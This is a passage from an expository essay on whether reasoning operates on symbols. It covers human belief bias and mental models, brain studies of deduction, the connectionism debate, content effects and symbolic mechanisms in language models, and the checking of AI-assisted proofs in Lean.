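Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true in real life, but it does not follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things and cheap cigarettes were harmless, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false.

A second syllogism keeps the pattern of the premises but states the other conclusion:

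No nutritional things are inexpensive.
Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive.
Therefore, some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

This one is valid, because the inexpensive tablets cannot be nutritional, but its conclusion seems unlikely. Evans, Barston and Pollard reported these acceptance rates across their three experiments.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
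| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

The students responded to both belief and form, since the numbers differ within each row and within each column. Form made a difference of 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable but only 18 points when it was believable. Perhaps people examine an argument more carefully when they doubt its conclusion.

Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit proposed another explanation in 2010, arguing that a believable conclusion makes people readier to answer "valid" without making them worse at telling good arguments from bad. If they are right, belief affects the answer more than the reasoning. A brain stimulation experiment by Takeo Tsujii and colleagues fits the broader idea that belief and logical judgment are partly separate. According to *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (Coetzee, Johnson and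 colleagues, 2022), suppressing activity in part of the left frontal lobe made people worse at syllogisms where logic and belief agreed, but not where they conflicted, and the belief bias disappeared.

### Rules or imagined situations

Psychologists also disagree about how people draw valid conclusions. Lance Rips and Martin Braine each developed a theory of mental logic, in which the mind contains formal rules similar to those of a proof system. Using one such rule, a person infers "there is a triangle" from "there is a circle or a triangle" and "there is no circle." On these theories, a problem is harder if it needs more steps or less familiar rules. Braine and colleagues used counts of these steps to predict quite well how hard people would find simple problems.

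Philip Johnson-Laird, who had studied with Wason, argued instead that people reason by imagining situations in which the premises are true. He called these mental models. A conclusion follows if it is true in all of them. This resembles checking the rows of a truth table, except that people usually imagine only a few of the possibilities. Problems are harder when people must keep more possibilities in mind.

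The two theories often make the same prediction. Most people find it easy to reason from "if the block is large, it is blue" and "the block is large" to "the block is blue." They find it harder to reason from "the block is not blue" to "the block is not large." Mental logic theorists explain that people have a rule for the first step but must construct a longer argument for the second. Johnson-Laird explains that people first imagine a large blue block, which does not help them reason about a block that is not blue.

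Yevgeniya Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird found a better test, which they published in 2000. Only one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

When asked whether there could be an ace in the hand, nearly everyone said yes. The correct answer is no, because an ace would make the first two statements both true.

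Johnson-Laird's theory predicts this mistake because it holds that people imagine what would make each statement true but leave out what would then be false. The first statement allows an ace, so they answer yes, forgetting that if the first is true, the second must be false. If people reasoned with valid mental rules, they should answer slowly or fail to find an answer, rather than almost all making the same confident mistake. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird also found that people made fewer mistakes when told to check their answers against the condition that only one statement was true.

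A defender of mental logic could answer that people apply valid rules to one statement at a time and overlook the first line. This is possible, but Johnson-Laird predicted the mistake before testing for it, so the result favours mental models for problems of this type. It does not show that people never use rules.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis could be true whichever side of this dispute is right. Johnson-Laird wrote computer programs that build mental models, storing each imagined situation as a structure of symbols, much as Gelernter's program stored its diagram. So even if he is right that people reason about situations instead of transforming sentences, those situations may still be expressions in a physical symbol system.

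### How spacing changes algebra

Algebra should be the best case for reasoning by form, because the letters in an equation usually have no subject matter at all. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, tested whether people use only the formal features of equations. They asked students at Indiana University to judge whether equations had to be true for all values of the letters. In some equations, they put the letters around a plus sign close together:

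a+b × c+d = c+d × a+b

The equation looks true because each side seems to contain the same two groups, a + b and c + d. But multiplication comes before addition, so the left side is a + (b × c) + d and the right side is c + (d × a) + b. If a, b, c and d are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left side is 11 and the right side is 9. Someone who added first would get 21 on both sides and wrongly accept the equation.

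Landy and Goldstone also used equations with the multiplied letters close together, which supports the correct order of operations, and others with even spacing. For half of the equations, the order made no difference to the answer. These served as a control, because if strange spacing only made equations harder to read, it would have affected them too.

The analysis covered 44 students, leaving out seven who did poorly even with normal spacing. When the order of operations did not matter, accuracy differed by only 2 percentage points between helpful and misleading spacing. When it did matter, accuracy fell from about 94 percent with helpful spacing to about 55 percent with misleading spacing, which is close to guessing. All but one of the students did better with helpful spacing.

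The students knew the order of operations, and the computer marked every answer right or wrong immediately. The spacing still made a difference of 14 points by the end of 240 test equations. Some students realized afterwards that the spacing had influenced them, while others believed they had followed the usual rule.

Three more experiments make it unlikely that the students were only reading the gaps as brackets. Landy and Goldstone put some of the letters inside ovals, replaced letters with longer expressions that looked alike, and chose letters that were neighbours in the alphabet. In each case, accuracy fell when the grouping conflicted with the order of operations, again mostly in equations where the order mattered. The effect of neighbouring letters was small, but students would not read p and q as bracketed together just because they are next to each other in the alphabet.

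A formal system contains no rule about how far apart its symbols are. Many theories of mathematical thinking therefore assume that people first turn marks on a page into a list of abstract symbols and then apply rules to the list. Under these theories, spacing should have no effect after the first stage. Landy and Goldstone proposed that people reason partly with the groups they see. These groups usually match the order of operations, because people tend to write multiplied terms closer together. Landy and Goldstone (2007) found such spacing habits in handwritten arithmetic and even in typed formulas of logic, and concluded that "formal notations are a kind of diagram." In *How space guides interpretation of a novel mathematical system*, people learned the order of two invented operations faster when the spacing matched that order.

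The students were using the shape of the expressions, including spacing, which the rules of algebra ignore. The results do not suggest that they were thinking about what the letters meant. This counts against the idea that only abstract form matters, but it supports Whitehead and Russell's view that a well-arranged notation helps people think. The experiments probably overstate how often ordinary spacing misleads people, because they used exaggerated spacing and asked students to work quickly.

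### Deduction and the language areas of the brain

If people reason by rules for symbols, it is natural to suspect that the symbols are words. Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, tested this by scanning 15 people as they judged two kinds of argument. One kind depended on words such as "if" and "or":

If both X and Z then not Y.
Therefore, if Y then either not X or not Z.

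The other kind depended on who did what to whom:

It was X that Y saw Z take.
Therefore, Z was seen by Y taking X.

Both arguments are valid. The participants judged 75 percent of the logical arguments correctly and about 90 percent of the linguistic ones. To remove the effects of reading, Monti and colleagues subtracted the brain activity they recorded when the same people judged whether such sentences were grammatical. The linguistic arguments activated the language areas on the left side of the brain. The logical arguments did not activate these areas, but did activate others towards the front.

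Coetzee and colleagues describe earlier, conflicting results from Carlo Reverberi's group, in which simple arguments with "if" and "or" did activate part of Broca's area, one of the main language areas. Monti and Osherson propose in *Logic, language and the brain* that people use language only at the start, to turn sentences into nonverbal representations. If so, differences between tasks could explain some of the conflict, because a test that does not separate reading from reasoning may measure both.

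A scan also can't show whether an active area is necessary for the task. Coetzee and colleagues therefore used magnetic pulses to briefly reduce activity in part of Broca's area in 15 people. They became worse at linguistic arguments but not at logical ones. Suppressing a frontal area that earlier studies had linked to deduction seemed to have the reverse effect, but the drop in logical performance was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that deduction doesn't require this part of Broca's area than that it depends on the frontal area.

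Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, combined brain scans with tests of people who had lost most of their language. They objected that the linguistic arguments in the 2009 study also activated areas that respond to any difficult task. To avoid this problem, they first located each participant's language areas by comparing activity for sentences with activity for lists of made-up words. Twenty-nine adults took part, 17 to 23 of them in each reasoning task.

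In one task, participants judged easy and hard arguments about blocks, like those in the dispute over mental logic. The language areas responded strongly to both, as expected when people read sentences, but no more strongly to the hard arguments than to the easy ones. Half of the arguments contained made-up words, as in "If the tep is ag," and the language areas responded about equally to these and to real words. Kean and colleagues suggest that people treated both kinds of word as variables because their meanings did not matter. If so, people can set meaning aside when a task allows it, much as Frege conceded.

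The two patients, S.A. and G.S., had severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. They could not reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin." But they could work out a hidden rule from examples, such as one that turns 1 2 3 into 3 2 1. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, scores similar to those of healthy people their age. Both also scored well above average on a test of completing patterns.

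These scores are hard to explain if reasoning always takes place in English. But there were only two patients, both had used language normally before their injuries, and neither took a test of deduction alone, because the arguments about blocks were verbal. Language may still be important for learning to reason. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* gives an example. A pigeon needs about 1,600 trials to behave as if it understands that when A outranks B and B outranks C, A outranks C. People trained in the same way need about 800, but most understand in one or two trials if somebody states the relations in words.

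Some recent studies complicate the separation of language and logic. Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, argue that language is critically involved in conscious thinking. They looked for brain activity common to picture puzzles and stories in Japanese Sign Language. The puzzles required people to follow a context or a sequence, so solving them may have involved language in ways that solving a bare syllogism does not. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, studied patients with brain damage and linked both kinds of reasoning to the right frontal lobe, whereas Monti and colleagues had emphasized areas on the left. Researchers are closer to agreeing that deduction extends beyond the language areas than to agreeing on where it takes place.

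### Mathematicians in the scanner

Few people do advanced mathematics by judging syllogisms. For *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 equally educated people from other fields. The participants heard statements about mathematics, history and nature, thought about each one for four seconds, and classified it as true, false or meaningless. One mathematical statement was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant."

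The mathematicians got 63 percent of the mathematical statements right and 65 percent of the nonmathematical ones. The other group got 64 percent of the nonmathematical statements right but only 37 percent of the mathematical ones, where guessing would give 33 percent. When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, they activated areas on both sides of the brain that had almost no overlap with language areas. The pattern was largely the same for algebra, analysis, geometry and topology. Calculation and the sight of numerals activated the same areas, and this overlap remained when Amalric and Dehaene excluded statements that referred indirectly to numbers.

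Difficulty does not seem to explain the difference, because easy mathematical statements activated these areas more than hard statements about other subjects did. The results also agree with what Einstein told Hadamard about thinking without words, and with *Thought Beyond Language* (Monti, Parsons and Osherson, 2012), which reported a separation between algebra and language.

The areas responded more to meaningful mathematical statements than to meaningless ones with similar words, so the mathematicians were doing more than recognizing mathematical vocabulary. But judging a statement in four seconds is very different from finding or checking a proof, and it favors people who already know the subject.

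In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari asked whether arithmetic provides the foundation for advanced mathematics or whether becoming a mathematician changes how a person does arithmetic. *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network* (Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues, 2026) followed children from preschool into elementary school and found that the basic network was already in place before schooling. That supports the first possibility, but the children were still far from learning advanced topics such as compact groups.

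### Symbols without words

Symbols in Newell and Simon's sense do not have to be words, so people could reason outside the brain's language areas and still reason with symbols. A computer running the Logic Theorist, for example, handles only symbols, although it has no language areas.

Monti and colleagues made this point about their own results. There may be a "language of thought," an idea Fodor made famous, whose expressions have parts and structure but are not in English or any other spoken language. People with aphasia could have it, and so could other animals. Kean and colleagues also regard as promising a symbolic theory in which people think with something like small computer programs that can represent how likely things are.

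Brain scans are poorly suited to testing such theories. A scanner measures changes in blood flow, averaged over many neurons. It can show that one area works harder than another, but not whether the neurons there store a rule, an imagined situation or something with no separate parts. Similarly, an engineer who measured the heat from a computer chip could see which circuits were busy without learning whether the program was taking formulas apart, as Wang's did, or consulting a diagram, as Gelernter's did.

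Activity in brain areas for space or vision would not settle whether people reason with symbols either. Mental models might be picture-like, but a program can also represent a picture with symbols. Kean and colleagues note that mental model theories predict activity in areas for spatial imagery and short-term memory. In their study, a network that responds to a spatial memory task was no more active during hard arguments about blocks than during easy ones. This result counts slightly against Johnson-Laird's theory, but people may have imagined the blocks in both cases.

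Brain-scanning studies of the tasks that revealed content effects are also few and small. *Dual-Process Theory of Thought and Inhibitory Control* lists a study of belief and syllogisms with 14 participants and one of the selection task with 12. For now, we can learn more about how people represent a problem from their mistakes, such as accepting a false equation because of a gap between two letters, than from where their brains are active.

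## What neural networks add

Newell and Simon claimed that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. In 1980 Newell supported this claim partly by arguing that the advances of symbolic programs "far outstrip" those of other approaches, including neural nets, as Rosenbloom (2023) recalls in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*. That comparison no longer holds, because neural networks can now converse, write software and find proofs of open problems in mathematics, although nobody wrote out symbols and rules for doing so.

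A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training changes the weights little by little to improve the network's outputs. A language model is a large network trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text.

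Most neural networks run on ordinary computers, which are physical symbol systems, but this is not enough to defend the claim that intelligence requires such a system. The network itself would have to work with symbols, as would a brain simulated cell by cell.

### The dispute of 1988

Connectionists try to explain thinking with neural networks. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky argued that intuitive thought takes place below the level of symbols. On his account, a concept is a pattern of activity across many units, and no single unit stands for it. Rules about whole concepts describe this system only approximately, much as Newton's laws approximate quantum mechanics. Smolensky made an exception for people who consciously follow rules they have been taught.

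In the same year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that nothing about networks in general explains the systematicity of thought, by which they meant that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbol system explains this easily, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts. But a network could have one unit for the first thought and an unrelated unit for the second. Labeling a unit "John" does not help, since the labels "are not part of the causal structure of the machine." McDermott had made the same complaint about programs called UNDERSTAND.

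Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could contain structured representations. They argued that such a network would merely implement a symbol system, as transistors do, so psychologists could keep their symbolic theories.

Smolensky answered with the tensor product, a way to store structure in a network. For example, the numbers (1, 2) might stand for John and (3, 1) for Mary. The network stores the lover's numbers plus the beloved's, and the lover's numbers minus the beloved's.

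| Thought | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (4, 3) | (−2, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (4, 3) | (2, −1) |

Adding the sum to the difference and halving the result gives the lover. For the first thought, this is (1, 2), or John. Subtracting the difference from the sum, then halving, gives (3, 1), or Mary. The network can recover John even though none of the four stored numbers represents him alone.

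Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the symbol for John is not literally present in such a mixture, so it cannot affect what happens next in the way a written symbol can. The mixture does differ from a list in this respect, but it passes Newell and Simon's test for designation, which is whether the system can use an expression to access something.

If neural networks implement symbol systems, Newell and Simon were right, because they never specified what a symbol system had to be made of. But researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it implements one.

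### Mathematics as something people learn

James McClelland, a psychologist who helped revive neural networks in the 1980s, has applied connectionism to mathematics, which had seemed best suited to symbolic theories. He and his colleagues hold that people acquire mathematical ability gradually through experience and reason largely about what expressions represent.

Kevin Mickey and McClelland studied this in trigonometry. Students had to simplify expressions such as cos(−θ), and those who pictured a circle of radius 1 tended to do better than those who relied on memorized rules. On the circle, cos θ is how far to the right a point at angle θ lies, and sin θ is how high it is. Changing θ to −θ reflects the point across the horizontal axis. Its height changes sign but its distance to the right stays the same, so cos(−θ) = cos θ and sin(−θ) = −sin θ. Better students may be more likely to use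 the circle, so the comparison alone does not show that picturing it caused their success.

Santoro and colleagues similarly argue that the meanings of symbols give mathematicians ideas about why a theorem might be true, and therefore about how to prove it. Neither argument shows that a symbol system could not do the same, since Gelernter's geometry program also consulted a diagram. But in both accounts, the knowledge comes from experience rather than from a designer's rules.

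### Content effects in language models

A network that learns to reason from ordinary text might do better when an argument's subject matter supports the right answer, as people do. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, including McClelland, tested this in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, first released in 2022. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen them in training, and gave the same problems to people.

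In the easiest problems, participants read a statement such as "If puddles are bigger than seas" and chose whether seas would be bigger or smaller than puddles. People and models nearly always chose correctly, and believability made no detectable difference to their accuracy. On syllogisms, both were biased towards accepting believable conclusions. On Wason's card task, most models did clearly better with realistic rules, and the larger models generally did better than people. Only the slowest 15 percent of people did better than chance, and only with realistic rules. When they made mistakes, people tended to choose the cards that the rule mentioned, while models more often chose a card to which the rule did not apply.

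Some critics had concluded from such errors that language models do not really reason. The paper objects that this assumes reasoning must work on symbols from which, in Newell and Simon's phrase, "all meaning had been purged," a standard that people also fail to meet. It suggests that the errors may arise because models copy mistakes in human writing, or because they learn to favor believable statements, which make up most of the text they have to predict.

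A neural network only does arithmetic, so it meets Fodor's formality condition as fully as the Logic Theorist did. But these results show that its judgment of an argument can change with the subject matter even when the logical form stays the same. So a process can be purely mechanical without reasoning by logical form.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked inside ten models for the cause. They used 1,280 syllogisms covering 64 types, with conclusions such as "Some dogs are canines" or "Some dogs are cats." The table shows how often one model, Qwen2.5-32B, accepted an argument as valid. Like the students that Evans, Barston and Pollard tested, it accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, both when the conclusion followed from the premises and when it didn't.

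| Argument | Immediate answer | After reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 33% | 13% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 2% | 0% |

Writing out its reasoning reduced the model's average content effect from 35 percentage points to about 10. For a newer model, Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 21 points to about 1.

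Bertolazzi and colleagues studied how the model represented validity by averaging its internal activity when it answered "valid" and subtracting the average when it answered "invalid." The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. They found another direction for true and false statements in the same way. The similarity between the two directions was between 0.53 and 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The validity direction had a similarity close to 0 with the directions for two other distinctions, such as whether a request was harmful. Adding the truth direction to the model's activity also made it judge invalid arguments valid. This is better evidence than the similarity alone, because it shows that the overlap can cause the mistake. Bertolazzi and colleagues then used the directions to separate the two judgments, which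 reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

### Separating form from content

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language technology, made this separation the goal of a 2026 contest. Entrants had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of whether they were believable. Some parts used 12 languages or added irrelevant premises. The score divided accuracy by a penalty for content effects, and the penalty also covered any general preference for answering "valid" or "invalid."

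*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small language model translates each sentence into first-order logic and a conventional theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. The system was 96 percent accurate on practice problems, compared with 84 percent for the language model alone. When the researchers gave the model the finished formulas and asked it to replace the prover, accuracy fell to 79 percent and the content effect grew. The formulas used names such as "electronicdevice," so the model could still see the subject matter, whereas the prover could use the names only to tell predicates apart.

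A prover can reach the wrong verdict on an argument if the translation it receives is wrong. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes a model that read "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as a statement that no humans are made of glass. The prover then correctly rejected the mistranslated argument. When used on every problem, this combination of model and prover was only 75 percent accurate. Five language-model classifiers voting together reached 93 percent, and 94 percent when the prover settled votes of three to two.

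Other entrants did better. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a model on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real-world terms, and it reached 96 percent. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) had a program extract each argument's form and look it up in a table of the 24 valid forms, and they got a perfect score on the basic English task.

The ranking exaggerated small differences between entrants. The English test had only 191 syllogisms, so a few random mistakes could look like bias. Kartáč and colleagues calculated that an unbiased system with 98 percent accuracy would lose, on average, more than half of the maximum score. By their analysis, only four entries to the basic task showed a content effect larger than chance could explain.

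Larger models can solve syllogisms without the logic program. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of them with invented words such as "blargs." Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6 were all at least 99 percent accurate. Their accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points between syllogisms where logic and belief agreed and those where they conflicted.

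The weaker models' much higher bias scores, up to 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B, are misleading because Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions with invented words as unbelievable. As a result, a program that always answered "invalid" would get 64 of the 82 problems in the first group right but only 20 of the 78 in the second, so it would appear to have a bias of 52 points without having any beliefs. Llama 3.2 3B did reject most of the valid arguments. The best models made hardly any mistakes, so this problem does not affect their result.

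By the end of 2025, the best language models judged short syllogisms almost entirely by their form, although they had learned from text full of content. Models have become much stronger since then, and syllogisms are too easy to show whether content still affects the models' longer arguments.

### Variables inside a language model

Accurate answers don't show whether a network uses symbols to find them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of Llama3-70B as it completed simple patterns. For example, given "lamp seven lamp," "moon green moon" and "river chair," the model had to continue with "river," because the pattern is ABA. In other problems the pattern was ABB, which would make "chair" the right way to continue "river chair." They picked the words at random, so the model could not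 rely on which words usually occur together. The model was right 95 percent of the time.

The mechanism they found consists of attention heads. An attention head compares one position in the text with earlier positions and copies information from those that match best. Three kinds of head work in sequence:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads** act at the third word of each complete example. They match the second "lamp" to the first and pass on mainly the position of the match, not the word. "Lamp" is now represented as "same as the first word," or A.
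2. **Symbolic induction heads** act at the end of the text. They look back at the third position in the earlier examples, find A both times, and predict that A comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads** find the word that has the role of A in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "river."

To test this account, Yang and colleagues used pairs of texts in which the same word had different roles. "Lamp" is A in "lamp seven lamp" but B in "seven lamp lamp." When they copied the activity of certain heads from the second kind of text into the first, the model's answer shifted from "river" towards "chair." Since the word was the same in both texts, the copied activity must have carried its role. The probability of the correct answer also soon fell to zero when they switched off the heads they had identified, but they had to switch off almost all of a comparison set to get the same result.

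The first two kinds of head kept some trace of the particular word, so the variables were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that such traces might explain some content effects. They also see their results as support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that thinking requires symbols, though not for the view that symbols must be built in. But they studied one model on one very simple task. Gary Marcus and colleagues found in 1999 that seven-month-old infants can tell such patterns apart in nonsense syllables.

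Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a similar task to see when such variables appear. They swapped a network's internal representation of A for that of B and measured how often its answer changed to match. The answer almost never changed with 200 training examples and always changed with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the swap worked 5 percent of the time if the network had learned two rules and 95 percent if it had learned ten.

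In another experiment, some words always had the role of A in training and others always had the role of B. When every word had a fixed role, the networks still solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, but swapping the roles inside the networks had almost no effect. The networks had apparently learned which words went with which role. With a vocabulary of 100, they failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

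This complicates the claim that symbols are necessary. A network can do a narrow task perfectly well without variables, but tends to develop them when its training is too varied for shortcuts. Networks with no attention heads also developed them, so the design of language models does not explain why variables appear. The networks that did use language-model designs did not work exactly as Llama3-70B does. They applied the rule by gradually transforming the representations of the last two words, without the second and third kinds of head.

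### Whether the variables are symbols in Newell and Simon's sense

The variables in Llama3-70B designate. Given A, the retrieval heads access "river," and the answer depends on that word. Yang and colleagues compare this to following a pointer to a location in memory. The address 20 in the list-processing example was such a pointer. The designation is internal because A leads to a word in the text, not to a river.

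Llama3-70B contains something like symbols, but the experiments do not show that it meets Newell and Simon's other requirements for a physical symbol system. The variable A stands for whichever word has a certain role in a short pattern, while a full symbol can designate any expression, however long or complicated. Nobody has shown that the model can build and change expressions made of these variables in arbitrary ways, or that it has a variable for each of its own processes.

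A language model that reasons in writing comes closer to a physical symbol system. It can write new expressions, which stay in the text until the space runs out, and it can write an instruction and then carry it out. When models reason step by step, the content of an argument has less effect on how they judge its logic, which fits the idea that written symbols help them set content aside. This is a reason to study the model and text together, but the text may not record everything that produced the answer, so it doesn't prove that the combination works as Newell and Simon described.

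### Rosenbloom's revision

Paul Rosenbloom, who developed Soar with Newell and Laird, proposed changing the hypothesis. He defines a symbol as an atom, meaning that it has no smaller symbols as parts and is distinct from other symbols. It can designate something or combine with other symbols, but need not do either. It can also carry a number, which makes it a hybrid symbol. His new hypothesis is that "hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action."

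His case for including numbers is good. A symbol system can carry out any calculation in principle, but if a mind has to weigh probabilities as quickly as it applies rules, working out each probability through a long series of rules would be too slow. Networks had also done better than purely symbolic programs at many tasks, so the record of those programs had become weaker evidence for the original sufficiency claim.

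The new claim about necessity is much weaker. Rosenbloom counts every unit in a network as a symbol and its level of activity as the attached number. A connection designates the process of multiplying by its weight. In his example, a pattern of activity in the first layer designates the word "Allen," which designates Allen Newell. But a procedure outside the network links the pattern to the word, so the example does not show that the network has access to either the word or Newell.

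Almost any machine seems to qualify under this definition. Even a thermostat's metal strip is a distinct part with a quantity attached. Rosenbloom accepts that a system with only these minimal symbols is a symbol system "of some sort," and the only exception he considers is that intelligence might depend on quantum effects. A definition this broad is open to Touretzky and Pomerleau's 1994 complaint that "symbol" becomes an empty word. It also makes the success of neural networks evidence for the hypothesis instead of a threat to it, without adding to what anyone knows about how networks work.

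Rosenbloom says he wants to avoid the question of whether networks have or need traditional symbols, which he thought nobody could settle without more evidence. Some has since arrived. In 2023 he noted that no network had mastered games like chess without an explicit search through positions. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a network that played online blitz chess at grandmaster level without such a search, although it had learned from the evaluations of a program that does search.

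Rosenbloom's list of optional properties is more useful than his hypothesis, because researchers can check separately whether a network's internal patterns designate anything, whether they combine into larger expressions, and whether any of them stand for processes. Suppose a network could do everything people can, and a thorough analysis found no expressions in it that designate anything. Such a network would refute Newell and Simon's 1975 claim, but Rosenbloom would have to count it as support for his hypothesis.

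## What computer-checked proofs show

Language models can now find proofs of open problems, and proof assistants, which are much simpler programs, can check them. Mathematicians use proof assistants on research that fills hundreds of pages, which is a far harder test of the claim that proofs can be checked mechanically than *Principia* was.

### How a proof assistant works

No mathematician can personally verify every result their work relies on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck." Lean, which dates from 2013, is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. People or programs write definitions, statements and proofs in its formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each proof against the rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted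 proofs. It doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof, as long as the kernel is correct. Lean's library, Mathlib, stores definitions and theorems that have already passed, so new proofs can build on them instead of starting from the axioms.

Proposition 2.01, which took four lines in the game based on *Principia*, takes one in Lean:

```
theorem pm2_01 (p : Prop) : (p → ¬p) → ¬p := fun h hp => h hp hp
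```

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| theorem pm2_01 | gives the theorem a name that later proofs can use |
| (p : Prop) | lets p be any proposition |
| (p → ¬p) → ¬p | states the theorem, with → for ⊃ and ¬ for ~ |
| := | separates the statement from the proof |
| fun h hp => | assumes h, a proof that p implies ¬p, and hp, a proof of p |
| h hp hp | applies h to hp, then applies the result to hp again |

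In Lean, a proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. The proposition ¬p is short for p → False, where False is a proposition that has no proof. Suppose h is a proof of p → ¬p and hp is a proof of p. Applying h to hp gives a proof of ¬p, which is a function from proofs of p to proofs of False. Applying that function to hp gives a proof of False. So h can be used to turn any proof of p into a proof of False, and a function that does this is a proof of ¬p.

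The kernel can check without this explanation that h takes a proof of p as its input, that hp is such a proof, and that the final result has the required form. Without the last hp, the proof would end with ¬p where the rules require False, and the kernel would reject it. The second hp also serves the same purpose as *Principia*'s axiom about a repeated alternative, (A ∨ A) ⊃ A.

Nobody has to write such proofs by hand. The article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves in two ways that p ∧ q implies q ∧ p (∧ means "and"). One version spells out the proof, and the other uses the single command "grind," which searches for a proof automatically. The kernel checks the result in both cases.

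The kernel can also have faults. In August 2026 Lean's developers published two reports on soundness bugs, which are errors that could let a false statement through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes the response, which includes four additional kernels that can recheck any proof. One of them, con-leche, can check the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote con-leche under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that the set theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. Like the rules in Wang's program, the kernel works without regard to meaning, but the argument for trusting it depends on an interpretation.

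De Moura has also presented theorem proving as a game. A slide in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, who called Lean "my favorite computer game." Writing a formal proof is like playing a game in that it has a goal, legal moves and immediate feedback on each attempt. Neither man was claiming that the symbols are meaningless, as a game formalist would.

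### Checking at the scale of research

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains over two million lines of code and covers most of undergraduate mathematics and much of what graduate students learn. Taylor, who studies differential equations among other subjects, took a Lean course in 2025 and thought he was probably its worst student. In early 2026 he and a colleague used language models to translate two of their papers into Lean within a month. More than a dozen people in his field have since done the same with theirs.

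Much larger translations followed. In September 2026, a group of AI agents at Anthropic formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using some 13 million lines. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November the company could do this in 30 hours. Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, which had grown to more than 500 pages, passed a formal check in November. That same month, Levent Alpöge obtained a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's models. Its Lean version is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

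The company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. This supports Avigad's argument that mathematicians organize their proofs so that small mistakes do little damage. But more people have relied on this classification than on most mathematics, and newer papers may have worse errors.

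On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 problems. About 45 percent came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

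None of the three papers had been checked in Lean, as Xena notes. A complete formal proof could not have contained the sign error, because the incorrect step would not have followed from the earlier ones. However, three papers are too few to compare error rates, and the papers without Lean code may have been harder to check, with or without Lean.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

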